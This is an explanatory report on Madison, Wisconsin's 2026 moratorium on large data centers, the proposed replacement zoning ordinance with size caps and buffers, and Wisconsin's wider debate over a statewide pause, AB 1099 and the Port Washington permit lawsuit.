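# Madison, Wisconsin's one-year moratorium on large data centers and the statewide debate that followed

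## What the Madison council passed in January 2026

On January 13, 2026, Madison's Common Council voted unanimously for a moratorium of up to one year on approving large new data centers. According to the City of Madison's *Temporary Data Center Moratorium and Proposed Restrictions* (2026), the moratorium applies only to new data centers that have more than 10,000 square feet of floor area and are the main activity on their property. It expires on January 24, 2027, unless permanent zoning rules replace it sooner.

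When the council voted, technology companies were building three very large data centers elsewhere in Wisconsin, and people disagreed about how the state should respond. Some wanted each community to set its own limits, others wanted a statewide halt to construction, and others wanted the state to regulate the industry without a halt. Business groups opposed moratoriums altogether. No developer had applied to build a large data center in Madison, and the council acted to give city staff time to write rules before one did.

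### From server closets to hyperscale campuses

A data center is a building, or part of one, that houses computer servers and their power supply and cooling equipment. The servers store files, run websites and do the calculations behind online services. They need cooling because they turn almost all the electricity they use into heat.

Data centers vary widely in size. New Orleans's *City Planning Commission Preliminary Staff Report on Data Center Guidelines* (2026) puts "enterprise" facilities at the small end. They serve one business or institution and may fill no more than a room or a closet. The New Orleans planners argue that regulations have to distinguish by size because larger facilities have greater effects, both in the noise and appearance that immediate neighbors notice and in the utility costs that a whole community may share.

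Hyperscale data centers are at the large end, often campuses of several buildings that draw hundreds of megawatts. "Hyperscale" has no single legal meaning. The Village of Ashwaubenon's *Ordinance O6-1-26*, from a suburb of Green Bay, applies it to any data center with at least 100,000 square feet of combined floor area or at least 20 megawatts of electrical capacity. For its own moratorium, Dane County, which surrounds Madison, defined it as at least 5,000 servers and 10,000 square feet, according to In Business Madison's *Dane County Board approves data center moratorium*. A compact building full of servers could therefore count as hyperscale in Dane County but not in Ashwaubenon. Madison's January ordinance doesn't use the term and relies on floor area instead.

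Artificial intelligence has shifted demand toward larger data centers. Companies train and run AI models on many specialized chips working together, which requires a large power supply. Cloud computing, the renting of storage and processing over the internet, also fills very large sites. Shepherd Express, a Milwaukee publication, slightly oversimplified the difference in a feature critical of the industry, which said that the data centers behind the ordinary internet can use existing infrastructure while AI needs enormous ones built for the purpose. Isthmus, a Madison newspaper, attributed the national building boom to both AI and cloud computing, and cited a Bloomberg projection that data centers would account for 8.6% of US electricity demand by 2035, up from 3.5% in 2025. Developers have looked to Wisconsin, Illinois and Ohio for cheaper land and power and for proximity to the Great Lakes.

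The January debate was about hyperscale projects like three in Wisconsin. Microsoft is building in Mount Pleasant, south of Milwaukee. The Daily Reporter (2025) put the company's investment in "another facility" there at $4 billion, which covers only that addition. In Port Washington, north of Milwaukee, the developer Vantage is building a campus for Oracle and OpenAI. Vantage Data Centers (2025) announced four data centers there, with completion planned for 2028. Meta's project is in Beaver Dam, northeast of Madison. Meta (2025) said it would invest more than $1 billion, and In Business Madison's *Meta to invest over $1 billion in Beaver Dam data center* reported that the site covers more than 500 acres and is expected to open in 2027.

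Published figures for Port Washington differ, mostly because they measure different things. *Municipal Regulation of Data Centers* (2026), a newsletter article from the Wisconsin law firm Boardman Clark, describes a 1.3-gigawatt campus that would need about as much power as half a million homes. Data Center Frontier's *Vantage Data Centers Pours $15B Into Wisconsin AI Campus* gives 902 megawatts, but this "critical IT load" covers only the computers. The cost figures differ more: Vantage's investment is $15 billion, while *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, projects a capital cost of $34.2 billion by late 2028. Epoch AI expects the site to hold the equivalent of about 2.6 million Nvidia H100 AI chips by then, and its higher figure probably includes the chips, which Oracle owns. For Beaver Dam, Construction Review Online (2025) gives only a rough order of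 magnitude for power.

| Project | Site | Power | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Mount Pleasant | 900 acres | Not stated | $4 billion for one added facility |
| Vantage with OpenAI and Oracle, Port Washington | 672 acres | 1.3 gigawatts; 902 megawatts for the computers alone | $15 billion; $34.2 billion in Epoch AI's projection |
| Meta, Beaver Dam | More than 500 acres | Hundreds of megawatts | More than $1 billion |

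Meta's campus will have over 700,000 square feet of floor space, according to WEDC, the state's economic development agency. That is 70 times the minimum size covered by Madison's moratorium.

### From the December protest to the January vote

Opponents of these projects were organizing across Wisconsin by late 2025. UpNorthNews reported that a petition for a pause had more than 1,200 signatures by November 26 and that organizers had planned actions for December 1 and 2 in Milwaukee, Kenosha, Beaver Dam, Menomonie, Janesville, Madison and Port Washington. CBS 58's *Milwaukee protest against data centers 1 of 7 held across the state* reported that a few dozen people marched in Milwaukee in 20-degree weather.

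Members of the Party for Socialism and Liberation, the climate group 350 Wisconsin and the protest group 50501 Madison protested in Madison on December 2, urging the city and other Wisconsin communities to adopt moratoriums. A week later, Mayor Satya Rhodes-Conway brought one to the council with the backing of 10 alders (council members). She told Isthmus that she shared residents' concerns about energy and water, but said she was acting because the zoning code did not define a data center. It is unclear how much the protest influenced her decision.

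The moratorium was almost certainly introduced on Tuesday, December 9, 2025. In Business Madison's *Madison mayor to propose moratorium on data center construction* placed the introduction at a Tuesday evening council meeting. Construction Owners' *Madison Moves Toward One-Year Data Center Pause* (2025) said "tonight," but the article was dated Wednesday, December 10.

At that point the proposal looked like a first for Wisconsin. Jerry Deschane, director of the League of Wisconsin Municipalities, which lobbies for local governments, told Isthmus that the league knew of no local zoning ordinance in the state that regulated data centers, though he said one might exist.

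The measure went next to the Plan Commission, which advises the council on zoning. On January 12, 2026, the commission unanimously recommended that the council adopt it, according to Citizen Portal's *Madison plan commission backs 12‑month moratorium on new large data‑center zoning approvals* (2026). That account is a machine-written meeting summary that misspells the planning director's name, so its details may be unreliable. The only live public speaker it mentions was David Aguayo of the Greater Madison Chamber of Commerce, who opposed the measure and asked the commission to send it to the Economic Development Committee first. Commissioners asked staff what the city could legally do and about working with a new Dane County committee on data centers.

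Support on the council had grown by then. Alder Sabrina Madison (2026), in *Note on video explainer + Meeting and Event Highlights*, listed the mayor and 12 alders, including herself, as sponsors. The council took up the measure on January 13. Government Technology's *Madison, Wis., Joins Other Local Govts. in Data Center Pause* describes a hearing at which a power engineer and an energy consultant spoke in favor and Aguayo again spoke against, saying a year was too long. Planning director Meagan Tuttle presented the pause as time to write clear standards for developers. Alder John Guequierre, a sponsor, assumed Madison would have data centers and saw the city's job as deciding which ones. The measure passed with no alder voting against it.

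The council enacted the moratorium on January 13, 2026, the day after the Plan Commission voted on it, but some reports confuse the two dates. In Business Madison's *Madison passes one-year moratorium on data center projects* says the moratorium passed on Monday, the day of the commission's vote. The Badger Herald, a student newspaper at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reports that city planners proposed the measure on January 12, about a month after the mayor introduced it. The City of Madison's *Meeting and Event Highlights for the Week of January 12, 2026* (2026) lists the commission's meeting on the 12th and the council's on the 13th.

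### How the ordinance works

The measure is file 91135 in Legistar, the city's online record of legislation. It created section 28.140 of the city's zoning code, Chapter 28 of the ordinances, and amended three existing sections to fit. *Wisconsin Moratoria* (mjbommar, 2026), an inventory of such measures, lists it as ordinance ORD-26-00002 and dates it to January 24, 2026, which is when it took effect, 11 days after the vote.

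The ordinance covers both "data centers" and "telecommunications centers", the older category under which Madison had handled this kind of business. The city's code did not define a data center, so a moratorium that named only data centers would have left room for disputes over whether it applied to a given project.

The moratorium applies to data centers with more than 10,000 square feet of floor area, a little under a quarter of an acre, regardless of their power demand, water use, number of servers or type of computing. The city says its zoning code cannot treat a data center for AI differently from one that stores business records.

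The pause covers a facility over that size only if it is the principal use, or main activity, of its property. Servers that support another principal use, such as a research laboratory or an office building, are exempt. Government Technology's report of Tuttle's remarks could be read to mean that servers in an office building are exempt only below 10,000 square feet, but the city's own explanation gives no size limit for the exemption.

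The moratorium works by withholding zoning certificates. Alder Derek Field, one of the sponsors, quoted the zoning staff's memo at length in the City of Madison's *Proposal to Establish a Temporary Moratorium on New Data Centers in Madison*. Madison's code requires a zoning certificate before any new use can occupy land, a building or a tenant space, and during the moratorium the city cannot grant one to a data center the ordinance covers. The city issues a building permit for a new use only after zoning approval, and it will not issue a certificate of occupancy without the zoning certificate. The moratorium therefore blocks a developer from converting an empty warehouse as well as from building on open land.

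According to the memo, the pause applies to new applications that the city receives after the ordinance's effective date. A developer who filed between January 13 and January 24 would therefore have been exempt, but no developer filed in that period. Data centers already in operation are unaffected.

The moratorium ends on January 24, 2027, 12 months after it took effect, or when an amendment to Chapter 28 on data centers or telecommunications centers takes effect, whichever comes first. The council may approve a short extension to finish specific work, but the city says it cannot use extensions to block development indefinitely or to wait for the state to act. The replacement ordinance reached the council on November 24, 2026, and the Plan Commission will not vote on it until January 11, 2027, 13 days before the moratorium expires. If the moratorium expires without a replacement, the old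 telecommunications rules will apply again. The city says those rules would allow almost any type of data center in the areas where businesses operate.

If a company applies to open an 8,000-square-foot data center and rent its servers to customers, the city can review the application under its existing zoning rules and issue a certificate if the site qualifies. The data center is the principal use, but it is under the size threshold. If the same company proposes 20,000 square feet, the city must refuse both the certificate and the building permit while the moratorium lasts.

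A laboratory that wanted 20,000 square feet of servers to process its own research data could go ahead through ordinary review, because the laboratory would be the principal use and the servers would support it. This holds even though the floor area is the same as in the application the city had to refuse, and the electricity demand might be too. The case would be harder if the laboratory rented most of the servers to outside customers, because zoning staff would have to judge whether the server hall still served the laboratory or had become a principal use.

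### The data centers Madison already has

The city did not have a full count of its data centers when the council voted. Staff told the Plan Commission that they had not tracked data centers comprehensively, and Pittman (2026) reported in Isthmus months later that planners were still working on an accurate number. Staff eventually combined records from the city's Building Energy Savings Program with commercial data center maps and found about 10 properties that appeared to contain a data center.

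None of the data centers on the 10 properties is hyperscale. On three of the properties, the data center is the principal use. One of these is downtown, one is in a mixed-use district and one is in an industrial district, and all three are smaller than 10,000 square feet. On the other seven, the data center supports another activity. Four of those are also under 10,000 square feet, and the other three are between 10,000 and 50,000.

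According to the Plan Commission summary, staff said in January that they knew of at least one existing facility that met the size threshold. This is consistent with the later count if that facility was one of the three larger ones that support another use. The later count also means that the moratorium would have blocked none of these data centers had it been in force when they opened, because none was both a principal use and large enough to be covered.

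The city says it has received no complaints about any of the 10. It had no proposal for a new data center when the council voted, and it still has none. At a public briefing in June 2026, Tuttle said the city knew of no single property large enough for a hyperscale project (In Business Madison, *Regulating data centers is front and center in Madison*, 2026). A developer might be able to assemble a site from several parcels on the edge of the city, most likely the eastern edge, where more high-capacity utility service is available.

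## The city's case for a pause followed by size limits

Madison's argument for the moratorium began with its zoning code, which did not define data centers and would have allowed very large ones in most business areas under the old telecommunications rules. Planning director Meagan Tuttle told the Plan Commission in January that those rules did not reflect how data storage and processing had evolved, In Business Madison reported. Alder Derek Field wrote on the City of Madison website that policymakers had no up-to-date way under the code to judge whether a data center's size or location was appropriate.

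The city also has little spare land. Mayor Satya Rhodes-Conway told Isthmus that a data center in the city would not necessarily be a problem, depending on its size and form. But she said many Wisconsin proposals called for "acres of one-story buildings", and cited one for 1,600 acres in DeForest, a village north of Madison. She acknowledged that data centers pay property tax, but with so much competing demand for land, she found it hard to imagine that one would be the "highest and best use" of a Madison site. Appraisers use that term for the most valuable use a property can realistically support. Field also worried that large data centers would displace the housing and "complete neighborhoods" in the city's long-term land use plans.

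If Madison waited for an application, it would have to start its review under its existing rules, and a data center may occupy its site for decades. No developer had applied by January 2026, so pausing then would do little harm, while a badly placed campus would be hard to undo. Alder Joann Pritchett told the council that delay was sometimes preferable to error, according to Government Technology.

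Field wrote that a handful of data centers already operated in Madison, "apparently without issue", and that they bring jobs and taxable property, which raises local revenue and offsets costs for other property taxpayers. In his view, recent proposals were larger and more numerous. He was surprised to learn from a brief by the Wisconsin Policy Forum, a research organization, that the state's demand for power and water had leveled off and even declined slightly in recent years as homes, appliances and factories became more efficient. Large data centers would reverse that trend. Field's favorable account of existing data centers makes a total ban harder to justify, but it is consistent with rules that become stricter as buildings get larger.

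The city's case was weaker on energy and water. Tuttle named both among the city's concerns in January, along with land and potential community benefits. Zoning can address land directly, but Deputy Mayor Christie Baumel explained at the June public briefing that Wisconsin cities cannot regulate how much energy or water a data center uses. City officials added that they could not require a community benefits agreement, in which a developer promises things such as local jobs or funding, as a condition of zoning approval. According to In Business Madison, they could seek such terms only through separate negotiations, generally over incentives or infrastructure. So although residents had raised many concerns, the year's work mostly concerned where data centers could go and how large they could be.

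### From the September framework to the November ordinance

City staff spent the first half of the year researching other communities' rules and meeting with other municipalities and outside experts. They presented their findings to the Sustainable Madison Committee on June 22 and the Plan Commission on June 29. On September 29 they brought the commission a draft framework of recommendations, without ordinance text.

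The framework would have kept hyperscale campuses out of Madison while allowing data centers of up to 100,000 square feet. According to *We Should Dream Bigger Than Data Centers for Our Communities* (2026), a Madison365 op-ed by former Dane County supervisor April Kigeya, the top tier, data centers of 50,000 to 100,000 square feet, would have been allowed in industrial districts outside the transit-oriented development overlay. The overlay is the area near major transit routes where special zoning rules apply. The map of eligible sites was not final when Kigeya wrote.

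Staff took the framework to the Sustainable Madison Committee on October 19, the Business and Economic Resources Committee on October 21 and a virtual public meeting on October 27. They then revised it, and the mayor and Field sponsored the resulting ordinance, which the council received on November 24. The City of Madison attributes three changes to community feedback:

- The maximum size fell from 100,000 to 75,000 square feet.
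- The buffer between the largest permitted data centers and residential areas grew from 300 to 500 feet.
- A new 300-foot buffer separates those data centers from other non-industrial areas.

The new maximum is about 1.7 acres of floor space, a little over a tenth of the floor area of Meta's campus in Beaver Dam. It applies to the total data center space on a zoning lot, with no exceptions, according to The Madison Focal's *Madison Proposes Ban on Hyperscale Data Centers as Moratorium Nears End* (2026). A developer could not avoid it by splitting 150,000 square feet between two buildings on the same lot.

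The ordinance bans data centers of every size from residential districts. Elsewhere, the rules depend on floor area:

| Rule | Up to 10,000 sq ft | 10,000 to 50,000 sq ft | 50,000 to 75,000 sq ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts | Mixed-use, commercial, downtown, urban and Traditional Employment | Campus institutional, and employment districts other than Traditional Employment | Industrial-Limited, Industrial-General and Airport |
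| Buffer from residential areas | None | None | 500 feet |
| Buffer from other non-industrial areas | None | None | 300 feet |
| Distance from another data center over 10,000 sq ft | None | 1,000 feet | 1,000 feet |
| Noise Mitigation Plan | No | Yes | Yes |
| Solid walls around mechanical equipment and generators | No | Yes | Yes |
| Ground floor | Off limits in most parts of the city | Off limits in most parts of the city | Off limits in most parts of the city |

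The districts in the table come from the city's summary, which probably simplifies the ordinance. The summary does not list Industrial-Limited for the smallest tier, but one of Madison's three small principal-use data centers is in such a district, and the city says the ordinance would permit every existing data center. So some districts that allow larger data centers probably allow smaller ones too. The ground-floor ban must also have exceptions, most likely in industrial areas, where it would otherwise rule out one-story data centers.

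Before construction, the developer of any data center over 10,000 square feet must submit a plan showing that it can comply with the city's noise ordinances. After a data center opens, the city would rely on fines, which a companion ordinance would significantly increase for daily and recurring violations. The higher fines would apply to all noise violations, not just those by data centers.

In December 2025, Rhodes-Conway said a more acceptable data center would have several stories, use closed-loop cooling, which recirculates water, and send its waste heat to a neighboring building. The city's proposed rules wouldn't require any of these features. The ground-floor ban comes closest, because where it applies, a data center would have to go above another use or in a basement.

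### Three buildings and a campus under the proposed rules

Suppose a company wants to rent 8,000 square feet in a downtown office building and fill it with servers for local businesses. The district allows a data center of this size without a noise plan or a minimum distance from other data centers. The company would probably have to use an upper floor or the basement, and Madison's ordinary noise limits would still apply to its cooling equipment.

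A 40,000-square-foot data center in a suburban office park would face more conditions. The employment district allows it, but the developer must submit a noise plan and put walls around the generators and mechanical equipment. The site must also be at least 1,000 feet from any other data center over 10,000 square feet, which rules out about 72 acres around each one. Three Madison properties have more than 10,000 square feet of server space, all of it supporting another business, and at least some are in suburban employment districts. If the city counts those server rooms as data centers under the separation rule, they would limit where the new building could go.

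The changes since September would rule out a 70,000-square-foot building in an industrial district 400 feet from the nearest residential area, because the draft's 300-foot buffer is now 500 feet. A site 600 feet from homes but only 200 feet from a commercial district would also fail, because of the new buffer around non-industrial areas. A 90,000-square-foot building could have qualified under the draft but now could not be built anywhere in Madison.

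The size cap and the separation rule both restrict data center campuses. For example, a developer might plan four one-story buildings of 60,000 square feet each on a square 40-acre industrial site. As a single lot, the site would hold 240,000 square feet of data center space, more than three times the maximum. Dividing it into four lots with one building on each would bring every building under the cap, but the site is only 1,320 feet on a side, so buildings in neighboring corners would be about 830 feet apart, too close under the separation rule. At most two buildings would fit, in opposite corners, and only if the city measures from building to building instead of between lot lines.

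The separation rule spreads data centers out but doesn't limit how many the city can have. The city's summary includes no citywide maximum, so a company with enough suitable land could build several 75,000-square-foot data centers at least 1,000 feet apart and run them as one operation. The buffers and Madison's shortage of large sites would make this difficult.

### How much power could a 75,000-square-foot data center use?

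Electricity use is a large part of the objection to hyperscale data centers. A power engineer who supported the moratorium in January told the council that the need for grid upgrades was a bigger issue than water. A data center's maximum power draw is its floor area multiplied by its power density, in watts per square foot. Madison's ordinance limits only the floor area, so it limits power only indirectly.

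Local laws that use both floor area and power give a rough range for power density. The Village of Ashwaubenon treats a data center as hyperscale at 100,000 square feet or 20 megawatts, a ratio of 200 watts per square foot. Code language from the City of Little Rock (2026) limits "accessory" data centers, which serve a larger business on the same property, to 25,000 square feet and 5 megawatts, also 200 watts per square foot at the maximum size. The City of Tucson's *Large Scale Data Centers Code Amendment Fact Sheet* (2026) proposes thresholds of 25,000 square feet or 20 megawatts, a much higher ratio of 800 watts per square foot.

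A 75,000-square-foot data center would draw 15 megawatts at 200 watts per square foot and 60 megawatts at 800.

| Floor area | Power at 200 watts per sq ft | Power at 800 watts per sq ft |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sq ft | 2 megawatts | 8 megawatts |
| 50,000 sq ft | 10 megawatts | 40 megawatts |
| 75,000 sq ft | 15 megawatts | 60 megawatts |

These ratios come from legal thresholds, not measurements of buildings. Tucson's proposal counts a data center as large if it exceeds either number, so the power threshold may be meant to cover small buildings with unusually dense equipment. A typical 25,000-square-foot data center does not necessarily use 20 megawatts, and 60 megawatts is better read as a high estimate than as a forecast.

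Meta's campus, which covers more than 700,000 square feet and would use hundreds of megawatts, allows a rough check. If it used 200 megawatts, its density would be at most about 286 watts per square foot, and a 75,000-square-foot building at that density would draw about 21 megawatts. If Meta's total were higher, the estimate would rise in proportion.

The cap would keep out projects on the scale of Port Washington, where the computers alone will need 902 megawatts. Even in the high case, Madison's largest permitted data center would use about a fifteenth as much. But the city's claim to be banning all hyperscale data centers depends on defining them by floor area. Madison could still approve a data center that Ashwaubenon or Dane County would call hyperscale. A 75,000-square-foot building reaches Ashwaubenon's 20-megawatt threshold at about 267 watts per square foot, which is less than the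 estimate for Meta. It could also reach Dane County's threshold of 5,000 servers with one server for every 15 square feet.

Power density also affects noise. City staff believe the limits on size and location would restrict mechanical equipment enough that data centers would be no noisier than similarly sized facilities already in Madison. This is plausible at ordinary densities, but a building with four times the power density needs roughly four times the cooling capacity and may need more backup generators. An operator could also switch to denser servers years after opening without adding floor space. The noise plan would cover the original equipment, so the city would then depend on enforcing its noise limits.

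A limit in megawatts would address power more directly than a limit on floor area, but Madison says it has no authority to regulate energy use, though it can regulate building size, lot coverage and distance from other uses. Ashwaubenon used megawatts to define which projects its moratorium covers, but using them to set a permanent limit would be a bigger legal step. Floor area is also easier to verify, since staff can check it on a building plan without relying on an operator's estimate of future demand.

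### Objections from residents and businesses

Some residents want no new data centers at all. The day before the October 27 public meeting, the activist group Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement published an unnamed environmental advocate's appeal for a large turnout (*Help stop new data centers in the Madison area!*, 2026). The advocate called the noise and pollution from data centers horrible and said they "don't respect borders".

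A week later the group published a petition to extend the moratorium for another calendar year. Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *Oppose Any Data Centers in Madison* (2026) objected to the draft's 100,000-square-foot limit, describing facilities of that size as proven threats to health, the environment and the economy. It offered no evidence about data centers as small as those Madison would allow. The petition called an extension a temporary fix that would give Wisconsin residents time to build a mass movement against large technology companies.

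The city responds that it can extend the moratorium only briefly, to finish writing the rules, so it could not add a year for opponents to organize. It did lower the cap to 75,000 square feet three weeks after the petition appeared, but it attributes the change to community feedback in general, and the petition may have had little influence.

In her op-ed, Kigeya agreed that Madison should keep out hyperscale campuses but criticized the plan for the largest data centers it would still allow. She took the requirements for walls and noise plans as an admission that these buildings would be loud, and said their future neighbors should have a say before the city finalized the map. She also worried that the map would reinforce inequities on Madison's north, east and south sides. Her example of a better ambition for the city was the planned passenger rail connection to Milwaukee, which had just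 received more than $218 million in federal funding.

The larger buffers partly address Kigeya's concern about noise. They don't resolve the concern about equity, because the largest data centers would still go into industrial and airport districts. The buffers reduce the number of eligible sites in those districts but don't add any elsewhere in the city. Whether the remaining sites would burden some neighborhoods more than others depends on where they are and who lives just beyond the 500-foot buffer.

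Business opposition focused on the moratorium itself. David Aguayo of the Chamber of Commerce told the council that a yearlong pause would hurt the city's technology sector. According to Citizen Portal's machine-written summary of the Plan Commission meeting, he called moratoriums "blunt instruments" that shut out investment. Staff replied that the moratorium had exemptions and could end early. At the council meeting, Alder Tag Evers told the Chamber that the city was not trying to shut out the industry and needed time to learn about it.

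The Chamber was right to expect the pause to last the full year. In June the city expected to have draft code in September and a final council vote, probably in December. Staff instead presented a framework in September and the ordinance in late November, and the council's vote has slipped into January. The delay lends some support to Tuttle's view that the work would take 12 months. It is hard to know how much investment the city lost, because a company interested in Madison had little reason to apply while the city could not approve its project.

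The November proposal, which would ban the largest data centers, is also stricter than the city's early statements suggested. The Badger Herald reported that the stated purpose of the January zoning amendment was to better accommodate potential large data centers while keeping to the city's sustainability goals. But unlike the moratorium, the November proposal offers businesses that need moderate amounts of computing nearby a way to get approval for a data center over 10,000 square feet.

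Alder MGR Govindarajan, who represents the campus area, told Isthmus that the country needed to think about regulating data centers "rather than prohibiting it altogether". He noted that the University of Wisconsin–Madison and local businesses already rely on them. That reliance is the strongest reason for a size limit instead of a complete ban. A ban would also stop the small facilities that have operated in Madison without complaints, and the companies and institutions that use them would have to get their computing elsewhere.

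Environmental advocates objected for a different reason, saying that even good local rules would not address most of the problem. Amy Barrilleaux of Clean Wisconsin, an environmental group, told The Madison Focal that Madison's rules could help people living near a data center but that the effects of large AI facilities extend beyond city limits. Rhodes-Conway partly agreed. She said the city was using the authority it had and urged state lawmakers to pass regulations that would give communities more tools.

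### The schedule before the moratorium expires

On November 30, the Plan Commission heard a staff presentation and public comment on the ordinance but made no decision. The Business and Economic Resources Committee and the Sustainable Madison Committee will review it next, and either may propose changes. Residents can comment to each committee in writing or in person.

The Plan Commission will vote on its recommendation on January 11, 2027. The ordinance then returns to the Common Council for public comment, debate and a final vote, and the moratorium expires on January 24.

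The council will have very little time to pass the new ordinance before the moratorium ends. The moratorium took effect 11 days after the council passed it in January 2026. If the new ordinance needs as long to take effect, the council would have to pass it by January 13, 2027, two days after the Plan Commission's vote, to avoid a gap. The council moved about as fast on the moratorium, voting the day after the commission did. If it takes longer this time, or if alders want substantial amendments, it could approve a short extension. Without one, the old telecommunications rules would apply from the end of the moratorium until the new ordinance took effect.

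## The case for a statewide pause

The environmental group Clean Wisconsin wants Wisconsin to stop approving AI data centers until the state has a plan for them. Clean Wisconsin's *Thousands sign petition to pause AI data center approvals in Wisconsin* (2025) reported more than 2,300 signatures on December 2, a week before Madison's mayor introduced the city's moratorium. Four other groups joined the call, including Citizen Action of Wisconsin and the Alliance for the Great Lakes.

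The argument starts with electricity. A utility may build a power plant in one county to serve a data center in another, and people near the plant breathe its emissions even though they had no say in the data center. Clean Wisconsin's president, Mark Redsten, said AI data centers had already led to approvals of gas-burning power plants, plans for a gas pipeline and another delay in closing a coal plant. According to the group's analysis, two of the approved data center projects will use far more energy than all the homes in Wisconsin combined.

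*Enact a Statewide or Regional Moratorium on Data Center Development*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, argues that a new data center in one city can raise bills for every customer in the utility's service region. If so, Madison's proposed size cap would not protect residents from the cost of serving a hyperscale campus elsewhere on their utility's system. The paper also warns that city and county moratoriums may push projects into neighboring areas with weaker protections.

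Local action has been uneven. WisPolitics reported that by June 2026, Madison, Dane County, Manitowoc County, Door County, Westport and the town of Cassville had passed moratoriums lasting one to two years. Brown County's board declined to consider one because the county lacks zoning authority. Construction continued in Mount Pleasant, Port Washington and Beaver Dam. Madison also lacks authority over energy and water use, which supports the claim that those problems need state action.

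The state could write rules without first stopping construction, but supporters of a pause argue that data centers and power plants last for decades, and that projects approved before the rules exist may never have to meet them. Clean Wisconsin says that without planning and full disclosure, the harm could be irrevocable. *Environmental Coalition Calls For Pause In Data Center Development* (Kilmer, 2026) reported that the Clean Economy Coalition of Wisconsin, an alliance of more than 50 organizations, wanted development to wait for plans to protect climate goals, energy infrastructure and utility customers. The Clean Economy Coalition of Wisconsin (2026) renewed the call in March, when the legislature finished its session without passing any data center bill.

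*The Data Center Reckoning Is Coming to Your State*, which the law firm Husch Blackwell wrote for developers, investors and utilities, concedes that this failure strengthened the case for a moratorium. The firm suggests that if lawmakers cannot agree on rules, perhaps the default should be to pause while they work on them. But a pause that depends on the legislature could last for years if lawmakers remain deadlocked.

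Some opponents of data centers don't want to rely on the legislature. Blaine Halverson, who organized against a $1.6 billion project in Menomonie, told WisPolitics that lawmakers did not understand the issue and were "playing political football with it". He thought residents and local officials should decide, and spent the summer promoting as many local moratoriums as possible.

### What Assembly Bill 1099 would have done

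In February 2026, a group of Democratic lawmakers proposed a statewide moratorium, which became Assembly Bill 1099 and Senate Bill 1061. Sen. Chris Larson of Milwaukee said it would last until residents had answers to the questions they were asking their mayors, legislators and the companies. According to Iron Mountain Daily News' *Lawmakers propose pause on data centers in Wisconsin* (2026), the sponsors told colleagues in a memo that they wanted time to write rules protecting utility customers, workers and communities, and did not intend to ban data centers permanently.

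The bill's text went further than the halt to construction described in the news report or the halt to new development described by Husch Blackwell. A draft from the Wisconsin Legislature (2026), whose terms match the official summary of AB 1099, would have barred anyone from *operating* a data center until state law met 14 conditions. Read literally, it would have let a company finish a building but not switch on the servers, and it would have shut down existing data centers above the size threshold because it made no exception for them. The sponsors may not have intended this, since their memo covered only future development.

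The bill set a low threshold. It covered any facility whose primary purpose was storing, managing and processing digital data if it had at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet or 100 megawatts of electricity demand. A 10,000-square-foot data center that drew 2 megawatts would have faced the same prohibition as a campus that drew 1,000 megawatts. Clean Wisconsin's petition, by contrast, concerns only AI data centers.

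The 14 conditions covered much more than electricity:

| Subject | What state law would have had to provide |
|---|---|
| Planning | A statewide data center planning authority, and restored power for the Public Service Commission (PSC) to do integrated resource planning |
| Utility bills | Bans on shifting data centers' energy and water costs, or the cost of their energy infrastructure, to residential customers |
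| Public money | An end to state and local subsidies, and a way to fund land and community recovery |
| Environment | Specific safeguards on air, water and noise pollution, and 100% of energy from newly built, "directly accessible" renewable sources |
| Wages | Prevailing or collectively bargained wages for building data centers, and the same for building their renewable energy projects |
| Openness | Public reporting of water and electricity use, and a ban on nondisclosure agreements with local officials and utilities |
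| Local consent | Approval by referendum in the municipality where the data center would go |
| Enforcement | Penalties specific to data centers |

In integrated resource planning, regulators examine how utilities intend to meet demand over many years, instead of judging each power plant separately. That condition directly addresses the complaint about piecemeal decisions, which participants repeated at a Citizen Action town hall in April, according to the Wisconsin Examiner's *Data Centers Make Wisconsin The Wild West Of Energy, Advocates Say* (2026). The referendum condition fits the statewide argument less well because it would have given a vote to residents of the host municipality but not to people who lived near the power plant or shared the same utility.

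The renewable energy condition might have been the hardest for developers to meet. On average, wind and solar farms produce well below their maximum output. If they averaged a third of their maximum, a campus running steadily at 1.3 gigawatts, the figure for Port Washington, would need about 3.9 gigawatts of new wind and solar capacity. It would also need storage or some other way to match supply to demand.

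AB 1099 had no expiration date, and its prohibition would have remained until the secretary of agriculture, trade and consumer protection decided that the law met all 14 conditions. Unlike Madison's moratorium, which expires after a year even if the council does nothing, the statewide prohibition would have stayed in place if the legislature did nothing. This arrangement gave the industry a reason to accept regulation, but it also gave lawmakers who wanted a permanent ban a reason to block regulation.

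AB 1099 never came close to passing. All eight sponsors were Democrats, and Republicans controlled the legislature. FastDemocracy's *SB 1061* (2026) shows that the Senate version went to the Committee on Utilities, Technology and Tourism on February 26, with no recorded vote. The Assembly version followed on March 13, near the end of the session. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislative tracking service, records that it failed on March 23 under Senate Joint Resolution 1, the session's scheduling resolution, which ended all unfinished bills.

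### The lawsuit that led to a state review

Environmental groups had more success in court. In July 2026, Midwest Environmental Advocates, a nonprofit law firm, sued the Wisconsin Department of Natural Resources (DNR) on behalf of the Sierra Club over permits for Vantage's campus in Port Washington. According to the Climate Litigation Database's summary of the claim, Wisconsin's environmental policy law requires an environmental impact statement for any major action that significantly affects the human environment, with a draft, a public hearing and a final version that responds to comments. The DNR had instead prepared a shorter analysis for the campus, which would include 45 industrial-sized diesel generators.

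The lawsuit alleged that the DNR dropped its plan for a full statement after Vantage said the requirement would "kill the project", News From The States reported. The groups had obtained messages between the company and DNR staff through open records requests. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the DNR had broken the law.

The settlement, which the Sierra Club (2026) announced on October 19, requires the DNR to complete a statewide "strategic analysis" of data center development by January 2028. According to Midwest Environmental Advocates' *Legal Settlement Secured by MEA and Sierra Club*, the analysis will cover water and energy demand, air quality, climate, and the effects of related power plants and transmission lines. The department must also study wildlife, invite public participation and post its documents online. Vantage will pay the full cost but says the DNR will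 control the work.

The review addresses the main concern of those who want a pause, the combined effect of many projects, which a permit review for one campus could easily miss. Midwest Environmental Advocates cites a PSC report that attributes a projected 40% increase in statewide energy demand over six years to three data center projects, one of them in Port Washington. The PSC expects new or upgraded gas plants to serve most of the added demand.

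The settlement does not stop construction while the DNR does this work. Vantage plans to complete its campus in 2028, the year the review is due, so the findings will probably come too late to change much in Port Washington. They also won't set binding standards. The DNR must still comply with the environmental policy law for each project, and Elizabeth Ward, who directs the Sierra Club's Wisconsin chapter, said she expected full impact statements for individual proposals when warranted.

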